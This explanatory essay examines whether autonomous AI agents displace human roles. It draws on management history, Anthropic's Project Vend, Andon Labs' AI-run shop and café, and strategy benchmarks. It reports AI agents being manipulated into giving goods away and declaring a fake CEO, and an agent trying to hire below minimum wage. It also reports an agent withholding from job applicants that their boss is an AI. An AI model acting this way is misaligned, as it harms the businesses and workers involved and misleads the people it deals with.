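# Whether autonomous AI decision-making displaces human strategists, supervisors and implementers

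## The three roles and what it means for an AI system to decide

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payment accounts or computer code. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer, whereas an agent can itself place an order, pay a supplier or change software. Some businesses now let agents do this without a person approving each step. Whether that displaces people depends a good deal on which of three kinds of work they were doing: setting a strategy, supervising its execution or carrying it out.

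In a chain of kitchenware shops that is thinking of selling camping gear, the strategist chooses the goal (such as more summer sales), decides which product lines to consider, and sets how much money and shelf space the new line gets. The supervisor assigns the search for suppliers, checks the contracts, corrects mistakes and deals with exceptions, such as a container of tents stuck at customs. The implementer negotiates with the supplier, writes the product descriptions and puts the stoves on the shelf.

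In a large retail chain, the strategists might be the board, the supervisor a category manager, and the implementers a few hundred buyers and shop staff. The owner of a single shop fills all three roles. Even in the large chain, the roles overlap. A category manager who receives a camping budget from above still has to choose between family tents and mountaineering kit, which is a small strategic decision. The roles therefore describe work rather than job titles, and a person can lose one of them to an AI agent while keeping the others. People also move between roles. A copywriter who used to write product descriptions and now checks the ones an agent writes has moved from implementing to supervising, because supervision includes checking the work of AI agents as well as people.

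### How much the AI system decides

An agent can have more or less freedom to act. The table shows four arrangements for the same task, ordering tents.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends | Ranks the suppliers | Chooses one and places the order |
| The AI acts after approval | Drafts the order and sends it once the buyer agrees | Consents to each order beforehand |
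| The AI acts while a person monitors | Sends orders by itself | Watches, and can stop an order |
| The AI acts, with an audit later or none | Sends orders by itself | Reviews past orders at the end of the month, or never |

An autonomous decision is one that takes effect without a person approving it first, so only the last two rows contain autonomous decisions. The buyer's part in the last three rows corresponds to the usual forms of human oversight, which are approval, monitoring and audit.

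Managers tend to describe this more loosely, as having a human "in the loop" or "out of the loop". For *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries for MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, and interviewed 11 executives. Chevron's chief data and analytics officer told them that a human always reviews the output there. A former head of generative AI at Truist Bank said he or she had used both arrangements, depending on the risk. The level of autonomy therefore describes a particular decision more than a system or a company. The kitchenware chain could let an agent reorder spatulas without review and still require a person to approve the first camping contract.

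In the same survey, 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 35% expected this to be true in three years. For AI systems working independently from humans, the figures were 14% and 39%. Ransbotham and colleagues describe the first change as 250% growth in AI decision-making authority, but the 250% is the difference between the share of respondents who agree with the statement now and the share who expect it to be true in three years. It doesn't show how many decisions respondents had in mind or how important those decisions were. The answers also date from spring 2025, a long time ago in this field.

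People can hand over work and keep the final say, which a single scale of autonomy doesn't capture. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI about 45 possible uses of agents, from booking travel to emotional support. Each person judged nine uses, one from each area of life. They were more willing to automate travel and communication, and less willing to automate health and professional matters. In their written answers, people often wanted the AI to do a large part of the task while a human stayed involved, monitored it or made the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has at least four components: who executes, how much the two sides collaborate, who leads, and who has authority. These are the stated preferences of individuals, mostly about their own lives, and a firm with wages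 to pay may well choose differently. But firms can also separate execution from authority. For example, an agent can do all of a buyer's paperwork while the buyer still decides what to purchase.

It is not always obvious who holds a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a given decision. The right is formal when it exists on paper and real when its holder actually makes the decision, a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built into a model of the firm. If a buyer approves two hundred draft orders a day without reading them, the buyer has the formal right and the agent has the real one.

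### Losing a task and losing a job

Displacement here means a fall in the number of people employed in a role because AI does its work. A role shift is a change in what people in the role do, without a fall in their number. Forecasts about AI and work often conflate the two, usually when they cite a figure about tasks.

A job is a bundle of tasks, so AI can take over some of the tasks without eliminating the job. Respondents to the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues expected AI to be able to do 46% of their job tasks within three years, which does not mean that 46% of jobs will go. Suppose an agent takes over writing product descriptions, which fills half of each copywriter's day at a retail chain. The chain could dismiss half of its copywriters, keep them all and list twice as many products, or have them check the agent's claims about waterproofing. Only the dismissals would be displacement,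 and the agent's abilities do not determine which option the chain will choose. Another survey finding is more directly related to headcount. Among organisations that already use AI agents extensively, 45% expected to have fewer layers of middle management. That is still an expectation, and a company can remove a layer while moving some of its people to other roles.

A real fall in the number of people with a given job title doesn't always mean that fewer people are doing the work. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?*, a short summary of a Washington Post analysis of US census data, describes a steady decline in frontline supervisors such as foremen and team leads since about 2000, while white-collar management jobs kept growing. Economists attribute much of this to employers relabelling many supervisors as managers, often with no real change in pay or responsibility, partly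 to make the jobs more attractive and partly to exempt them from overtime rules.

### The forecast of 1958

Predictions that machines will take over managers' work are nearly as old as business computing. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast in *Harvard Business Review* that computers would thin out middle management by the 1980s. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, set out the reasoning behind this forecast and later ones. Middle managers mostly carried information between the top of the firm and its operations. Computers could do that instead, so top managers could exchange information with operations directly and make more of the decisions themselves. Most of the remaining middle managers would move down into routine work and a few would move up, leaving the organisation shaped like an hourglass.

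The results were unclear in the 1980s. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, observed that many of the early predictions had not come true. Others thought that middle management was finally shrinking. A 1988 estimate put the number of US middle-management jobs eliminated by information technology at about two million, almost a third of the total, and the management writer Peter Drucker was associated with a forecast that more than 60% would go over the following decade.

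Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed the empirical studies and found support for both sides. Whisler himself had interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and reported fewer levels of management after computerisation. A study of the US economy between 1975 and 1985 found that industries that invested more in information technology came to employ fewer managers and more sales workers. On the other side, a study of a shoe manufacturer found that computer systems cut clerical staff by 17% but increased managerial staff by more than 22%. Automation was also associated with more managers and more levels of hierarchy among 110 manufacturers in New Jersey.

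Computers took over part of the manager's work, yet they led to more managers. One explanation is that relaying information was only part of the job, and other duties quickly filled the time that computers freed. A study of 53 US state employment agencies described a "cascade" in which automation relieved the lowest managers of routine work. Their bosses noticed the slack and passed some of their own duties down, which freed the bosses to take on duties from the level above, and so on upwards. Computers also produced a great deal of new information that somebody had to interpret.

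Pinsonneault and Kraemer prefer an explanation based on control. Where top managers decided both how the firm used computers and how it ran more generally, they tended to use the technology to cut middle managers. Where those decisions were made lower down, middle managers used it to add to their own numbers. This explanation fits the conflicting results fairly well, though Pinsonneault and Kraemer offer only one case study as a fresh test and call its support preliminary. They also acknowledge that only one of the studies pointing to a decline defined "middle management" at all.

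Present-day totals have the same problem. Data USA's *Management occupations* puts the US workforce in this category at 17.5 million in 2024, up 2.8% in a year. Management in general has plainly survived the spread of computers, but the category is broad (construction employs more of these people than any other industry), so the total cannot show what happened to the layer of management Leavitt and Whisler wrote about.

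### Today's answers

In the October 2026 commentary *AI agents need middle managers too*, Kai-Fu Lee calls the 1958 forecast early and "only half right" because computers automated many of the managers' tasks but never replaced the managers. Lee, who used to run Google's business in China and now heads the AI company 01.AI, argues that managers will remain this time too, but that their job will change.

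The argument starts from the premise behind the old forecast, that a company is in effect an information system and middle management exists because no executive can read every document and speak to every employee. Each level that passes a message on can degrade it. AI can now read the meeting transcripts, support tickets and shared files directly. At Lee's own company, a system with access to all corporate records, which colleagues call "Kai-Fu's Boss AI", found two teams that had spent three months building the same feature without anyone noticing. Lee expects jobs that consist of moving and reconciling information to gradually become irrelevant. He expects companies to then have a shorter chain of command, with an executive team at the top and below it "directly responsible individuals", each of whom owns an outcome such as a product or a market from beginning to end.

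Lee thinks managers survive this because someone must direct the agents' work and bear the consequences, and because mentoring people and dealing with partners still take a human. Lee cites Google in the early 2000s as a warning. Its co-founder Larry Page tried to do without managers, was overwhelmed by expense reports and personnel disputes, and brought them back within months. This is an opinion piece that rests on a few episodes, several of them from companies where Lee worked. It is also less reassuring than its title, because Lee writes that *some* middle managers in large organisations will become the new outcome owners but doesn't say how many. The argument therefore describes a changed role for those who stay and what looks like displacement for others.

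Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, expects AI to displace supervisors first. The founders of Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, expect AI to run whole organisations. "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization," one of them, Lukas Petersson, is quoted as saying in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By June 2026 Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that agents already run real businesses with no human decision-maker. The founders describe their work as safety research to find out where such organisations fail before they become common. The company's entry in Y Combinator's start-up directory, *Andon Labs*, calls the safety that people expect from humans in the loop "a mirage".

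Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI capabilities will. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) for treating AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform to ease such bottlenecks, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. On their view, an agent could be quite capable of choosing and running the kitchenware chain's camping line, while the company takes years to reorganise itself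 around the agent's decisions.

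## AI agents put in charge of shops and a café

An established company has to reorganise before it can act on an agent's decisions. Andon Labs avoids that step by building small businesses around an agent from the start. It first did this with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and more recently has done it alone. In these businesses, the agent does a strategist's work by choosing what to sell and setting prices, and a supervisor's work by dealing with suppliers and staff, while people stock the shelves.

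### The lunchroom shop

Project Vend began in 2025 as a small fridge with an iPad attached, in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of it. Its goal was to make a profit. Claudius tracked stock, chose new items to carry, set prices and dealt with customers. Workers from Andon Labs helped fill the fridge.

The shop lost money at first, largely because Claudius was too nice. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking either, offered discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items. Employees could talk it into bad deals, and it sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the model's training to be helpful led Claudius to do business like a friend rather than a merchant.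 Claudius also lacked basic tools. Until the experiment's second phase, it could not always see what it had paid for an item, so it was easier to sell at a loss by accident.

That second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, changed many things at once. Claudius got newer models, a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius set prices on its own but still could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the agent always had to check with a human before buying anything.

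Anthropic also had a second agent, Seymour Cash, manage Claudius as CEO. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. Cash announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that margins could not be below 50%.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer, but it granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Some nights the two agents talked until morning, exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of its CEO.

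Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, which is probably why Cash was so bad at catching Claudius's mistakes. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were keen. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. A human supervisor might not have known about the law either, but would have had different blind spots from Claudius's.

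Giving Claudius a checklist worked better than giving it a boss. Anthropic began requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes it made. Anthropic also had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. Anthropic thinks the clear separation of roles was part of the reason.

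This ranking is Anthropic's judgement. Nobody tested it by running the shop with the checklist but without the CEO, or the other way round. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have helped the accounts under any management. The ranking still makes sense, because a procedure adds the habit of checking that the agent lacks, while a superior built on the same model has the same habits as its subordinate.

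### Customers who try to cheat

Claudius became fairly competent with customers who dealt in good faith but remained easy to fool. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the CEO "Big Dawg", then proposed changing this to "Big Mihir" after a colleague, Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to take control back. When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

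Anthropic then gave the agent, Claudius, to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for a harder test. According to Futurism's *King Claudius*, about 70 journalists could use it. One of them sent 140 messages to persuade it to hold a two-hour event where everything was free. Another convinced it that charging for goods at all broke the newspaper's policy, and prices soon dropped to zero. Claudius also gave away a PlayStation.

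This test exaggerates the danger for a lunchroom shop, because most shoppers don't spend an afternoon trying to bankrupt one. It is more relevant to a larger business, where a supplier negotiating a big contract with an AI buyer would have good reason to send 140 messages.

Andon Labs had other machines too, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, with more than 500 users and total sales of over $14,000, or roughly $2,000 a machine. The company also runs Vending-Bench, which tests models on a simulated vending business. A simulation is cheaper and easier to repeat than a real fridge, but its designers have to think of the difficulties in advance, and few would probably think of onion futures. Anthropic says it ran a real shop partly because of this limit, and that the shop exposed it to a variety of situations it had not expected.

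### A shop with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon committed to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Luna had a corporate card, a phone, an email account, and access to the internet and the shop's security cameras. Andon instructed it to turn a profit.

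Luna made far more of the decisions than Claudius had. It chose the name, logo, interior design, opening hours, prices and stock, which consists of books, candles, games, art prints and branded merchandise. It also found contractors and commissioned a mural. The founders had made the largest strategic choices by deciding to open a physical shop and setting its location and budget, but they let Luna decide what kind of shop it would be.

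*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock, rotas and the website, mostly without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and changes to employees' schedules. It refers broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" to what it calls the Board, meaning the people at Andon Labs. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but other accounts agree about the routine decisions. According to Moneywise, Andon's operations team still approves significant purchases.

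Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It told some applicants that their boss would be an AI system only if they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse people and put off good candidates.

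Luna began making mistakes almost at once. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend and had to find an employee at the last minute. It could not draw its logo, a simple smiley face, the same way twice. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. Later in April, more scheduling errors closed the shop for three days, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

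Most of these errors are funny and cost little. The rota errors are more serious because scheduling is one of a shop supervisor's most basic duties.

The way Andon divided authority between Luna and the staff caused another problem. Customers pay by speaking to Luna, for example over a telephone in the shop, and the clerks may not take the money themselves. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or a payment app, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. An ordinary shop can keep selling when its manager is out because the manager has authorised the staff to take payments.

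### Lateness, leave and the first dismissal

Andon Labs calls what happened next the first known case of an AI boss firing a human, although companies have long used simpler software to rate and discipline workers. Readers can follow the case step by step in the logs and messages that have since come out.

Andon asked Luna whether the shop had any basic rules for employees. The shop had none, so Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

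One employee began arriving late almost every day and was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one Sunday, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. In messages quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the employee said one morning that they would arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem, that there was no need to rush and that the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

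Andon's staff eventually intervened and told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It wrote that it did not think the case had reached the point of dismissal, because there was "no prior formal step on file", but that it was ready to go further if Andon saw reason to.

A member of Andon's staff told Luna that several conversations about the employee's lateness had already taken place offline and that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the employee's shifts, then asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended parting ways. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted, according to The Indian Express' summary of the interview in *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*.

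People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it. The dismissal took place in July, and Andon announced it on August 14.

The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with Luna's own message that no formal step was on file, or with the cheerful reply about the quiet first hour. Luna may have coached the employee informally, but it does not seem to have used the disciplinary process it had designed.

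Formally, an AI manager did decide to fire someone, since Luna made the recommendation. But when Luna first assessed the case using the handbook, it chose a warning, and it changed its answer after a person supplied new facts and a strong hint. Luna endorsed something that Andon's staff had more or less decided already, which reverses the roles in the case of a buyer who approves an agent's draft orders without reading them.

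Andon has also said that most other models would have done the same. If those models received the same leading question, their agreement reflects the question more than their judgement as managers.

The episode is better evidence of what Luna failed to do without help. Luna can react quickly to a single event. After Andon had approved the dismissal, the employee messaged that they were leaving the shop mid-shift. Luna told them to come straight back, checked the front-door camera, saw an empty shop with its door open, and wrote up the incident for the Board. But each of the seventeen late arrivals was easy to excuse, and Luna could have seen the pattern only by remembering the earlier ones and comparing them with a rule. Andon similarly explains that current agents follow detailed instructions well but do not consistently remember earlier decisions or take the initiative.

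Luna was also lenient, much as Claudius had been with its customers. Petersson thinks a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier, and a clerk at the shop agreed. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest they had ever had and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". The co-worker worried less about the dismissal than about Luna's failure to make money.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk who called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back room, because going there would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and kept asking for it to be removed. The clerk felt almost in charge of the shop and described Luna as "an AI that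 has a checklist". By this account, the clerk was officially an implementer but had taken over part of the supervisor's work by judging which instructions made sense.

Petersson does not expect the leniency to last. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that if such models can also fire people, the result may be a future humans don't want to live in. One reluctant dismissal is little evidence for or against this prediction about later models.

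### The money

Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. The shop lost about $13,000 within its first weeks, and after five months its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. Petersson attributed the losses partly to Luna's approach to management and partly to its business decisions.

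The fall in the balance is only a rough measure of how the shop is doing. Some of the money presumably bought stock that is still on the shelves, which would make the true loss smaller. But Accounting Today lists the rent separately from Luna's budget. If Andon pays it separately, five months of rent would add $37,500 to the cost, almost doubling it.

A reporter from SFGate visited the shop in September 2026, and Slashdot quotes the article at length. The reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the shop is in a good spot for passers-by, and compared the stock to "white elephant Christmas gifts". To buy a root beer, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and explain to Luna that an Olipop is a soda, not a lollipop. About $60,000 of the budget was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. This shortfall matters for displacement because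 an owner would replace a manager with an agent mainly to save money.

### Which model was in charge

Reports disagree about which model Luna was running at the time of the dismissal. The Next Web named Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs said in its own announcement that it was Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web probably repeated older information, since Luna used Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened and Petersson told KTVU in April that Andon would change models as new ones came out.

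| Business | Model |
|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (reported June 2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Project Vend, second phase (reported December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Andon Market at its opening (April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Andon Market at the dismissal (July 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The changes make it harder to judge any one model from the shop's record. Sonnet 4.6 was responsible for the toilet seat covers and the closures in April. The lateness went on for months, so a model may have carried over some of its predecessor's excuses, along with a handbook that it had not detected. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the rota errors of April 2026 are a poor guide to how those would perform.

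### The café in Stockholm

Andon also opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent autonomously advertised the job, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made offers.

Mona's purchasing was worse. The blogger Willison (2026) relays examples from Andon's own account. In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see.

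Mona's ideas about the tomatoes and eggs would sound reasonable to someone who has never worked in the kitchen. The baristas knew better, but they apparently learned of the orders too late to stop them and could only correct their supervisor afterwards. Requiring a barista to approve new ingredients would have prevented the egg order with almost no effort.

### What people still did

Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. People nevertheless did a good deal of the work at Andon Market:

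- The founders signed the lease and helped with permits and other legal matters, with which Luna sometimes struggled.
- Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that, as the company puts it, nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.
- Andon's operations team approves significant purchases.
- The clerks open the shop, put goods on the shelves, greet customers and watch for shoplifters.
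- A member of Andon's staff gives Luna regular direction, and it was this person who sent it back to its own handbook.
- Andon reviews any decision that might be illegal or unethical, and a human told the employee about the dismissal.

People kept a part in all three roles. They set the strategy by choosing the location, the budget and the goal, and they supervised Luna by approving purchases and redirecting it. The clerks' work was implementation. Luna took over most of the routine decisions between strategy and implementation, such as prices, orders and schedules.

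Luna didn't take a shop manager's job, because the shop was new, and the experiment created a few retail jobs. An owner who wanted to copy it would need to know how many hours Andon's staff spend directing and fixing the agent. A shop manager may well cost less than running an agent and paying engineers to look after it.

The legal arrangement would also differ elsewhere. Andon employs the staff, reviews what Luna does and has promised to step in. The Next Web doubts that an ordinary employer would be so careful, and points out that liability becomes much harder to settle when nobody takes responsibility for the agent.

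### An experiment that can afford to lose money

Andon Labs' business is testing what AI systems can do in the real world, and its founders said from the outset that they did not expect the shop to make much money. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls it part store and part social experiment. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon. Mistakes that would embarrass an ordinary retailer are useful to Andon as research findings, and they often bring it news coverage.

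An owner who needed the income would surely have let the clerks use the till and stepped in long before the seventeenth late arrival, so the loss reflects Andon's patience as well as Luna's judgement. No human manager ran a comparison shop on the same street with the same $100,000, and many new shops with human managers lose money in their first five months. The loss therefore cannot show that agents are worse at strategy than people, a question that researchers have tested more directly.

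These experiments show that an agent can recruit staff, order stock and keep a shop going for months. They also show which failures appear when people hold back from intervening. Several recur from one business to the next: the agents are too lenient, lose track of their own rules, and know too little about the physical place they manage. The experiments can't show how often a company trying to make money would tolerate those failures, or how many managers it would employ if it did.

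Andon's next product may provide some evidence on that. In September 2026 Andon announced Pion, a version of its own platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone, banking and a web browser. These users may be less willing than Andon to accept a loss of $39,000. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list.

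## AI models tested on strategic decisions

Researchers can make a fairer comparison than Andon Market allows by giving AI models and people the same decision, or by putting many models in charge of the same simulated company. These tests also separate the parts of a strategist's job. At the kitchenware chain, the strategist has to work out that the real problem is empty shops in July, forecast whether camping gear will sell, choose between camping gear and garden furniture, and spread a budget over several years. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

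### Forecasting and choosing between options

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. They made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so the results could not be looked up or included in a model's training data. People and models read the same summary of each project, which was about 500 words long and left out the product's name and the amount raised so far.

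For every pair of the 30 projects, each model picked the one it expected to raise more. Each model saw all 435 pairs twice, once in each order, in case it favoured whichever project came first, making 870 comparisons per model. The researchers ranked the projects by number of wins and calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the real one. A rank correlation is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order.

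The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models came close. The human rankings scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order, or roughly 340 of the 435. Random guessing would get half right, and the best human got 67% (about 60% according to the paper's introduction).

This percentage counts all pairs equally, so putting two flops in the wrong order lowers it as much as ranking a flop above a hit. Investors care far more about the hits, and the amounts raised ranged from $10 to almost $482,000. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each forecaster's top five projects had raised, as a share of what the real top five raised. The share was more than 83% for several models, only 50% for the best-ranked investor, and 85% for a group of ordinary managers, even though the group ordered the whole list badly.

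The comparison between people and models is uneven, because the human range of 0.04 to 0.45 covers only four rankings. Three came from investors, who were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme with earlier careers in fields such as venture capital and banking. They ranked all 30 projects directly, a method that Csaszar and colleagues consider more error-prone than comparing pairs. The fourth, which scored 0.19, combined the answers of 346 managers recruited online, each of whom judged only three pairs and so saw at most six projects. A ranking that combines hundreds of people with different tastes will be noisier than one from a single model that judged every pair.

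The gap between Gemini and the managers is clear, but the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Still, the three investors did the same task under the same conditions, and one did hardly better than chance. A fund hiring one of the three would have had no obvious way to tell in advance which was best.

Merging the best investor's ranking with that of Gemini, the best model, produced a worse forecast, which scored 0.67 against 0.74 for Gemini alone. Averaging helps when two forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but if one is much better, averaging moves the better ranking towards the worse one. Merging Gemini's ranking with that of another strong model, GPT-5 Mini, gave a score of 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

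Csaszar and colleagues call the merged rankings human-AI teams, although the investor and the model did not communicate. A team in which the investor questions the model's reasoning or supplies a fact missing from the summary could do better, but an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim is not very encouraging. Managers who used AI under time pressure considered more factors, but they felt more overloaded and less like owners of the decision, and their forecasts did not improve. The experiment appears in a special issue of *Strategy Science* on whether AI can do strategy, which the journal's editor-in-chief introduced in Zenger (2026), *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue*.

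AI also seems to help with larger investments than Kickstarter projects. In the same issue, Qu, Kumar and Tong used machine learning to predict the stock market's reaction to acquisition announcements, and found that the predictions improved the choice of deals. The market's reaction is a convenient measure because it comes within days, but it reflects only investors' first opinion of a deal whose results may take years to become clear.

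If these results hold up, the people most exposed to displacement are those who screen proposals, such as a venture fund analyst who reads a thousand pitches and forwards fifty. Csaszar and colleagues think humans would still contribute by asking the right question, assembling the information and acting on the forecast. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* similarly suggests that firms may come to compete on how well they use AI forecasts rather than on forecasting skill.

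### Allocating resources over several years

A strategist's budget allocation this year limits what the company can do in three years, whereas a Kickstarter forecast is a single answer with no later consequences for the forecaster.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used a simulation that business schools use to teach this problem. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a newer type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into sales of the older battery. The supercapacitor can make up for the lost sales, but only if the player has funded it for years with no visible return. Players who miss their sales forecasts badly,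 or lose money three years in a row, are fired.

Teaching materials for the simulation are public, so a model might win by recalling them. To prevent this, Allen and McDonald rewrote the briefing and renamed the company, the products and the customers. Four of six models could explain the simulation when given its real name, but none could when given the new one.

The study compared 34 models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. Scores rose from GPT-3.5 onwards until several models available by early 2025, including OpenAI's small o3-mini, beat the students' average. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than both the students and the earlier models. The newer models typically made a good profit on the old battery and neglected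 the new one. GPT-5, for example, stopped research on the new battery, a supercapacitor, because of its long lead times.

This decline partly reflects how the simulation defines success. The instructions asked for strategic decisions without saying what to maximise, and two thirds of the score depended on revenue, so a model that assumed a company should maximise profit lost points. Allen and McDonald checked this by running the models again with an instruction to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, which suggests that misunderstanding the goal was only part of its problem. But o3-mini, the earlier winner, spent so much on the new battery that it ruined the old business and often lost the job early. Adding one instruction made the best model perform poorly, and somebody has to decide what the instructions are.

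### Two tests called CEO-Bench

In 2026, two unrelated groups each published a test called CEO-Bench. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, in which AI models had to move capital between the divisions of a fictional company. They received conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom knew something the others did not. The test used fixed rules to score each plan on whether it reconciled the advice, suited the company's situation, took account of earlier decisions and respected limits such as the maximum a division could receive.

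The five models mostly produced valid plans across the 13 scenarios. The strategy in these plans was weaker, and Dai and colleagues name three typical failures:

- **Single-advisor capture**, when the model follows one executive and ignores the rest. In one scenario, a company had cash for about eight months. The marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of its capital, while the finance chief warned that a large shift could alarm the lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%.
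- **Conservative default under ambiguity**, when the model makes a safe plan that is too timid for the situation. This was the most common failure.
- **Historical amnesia**, when the model treats each round as a fresh problem and, for example, funds a division heavily, cuts it, then funds it again.

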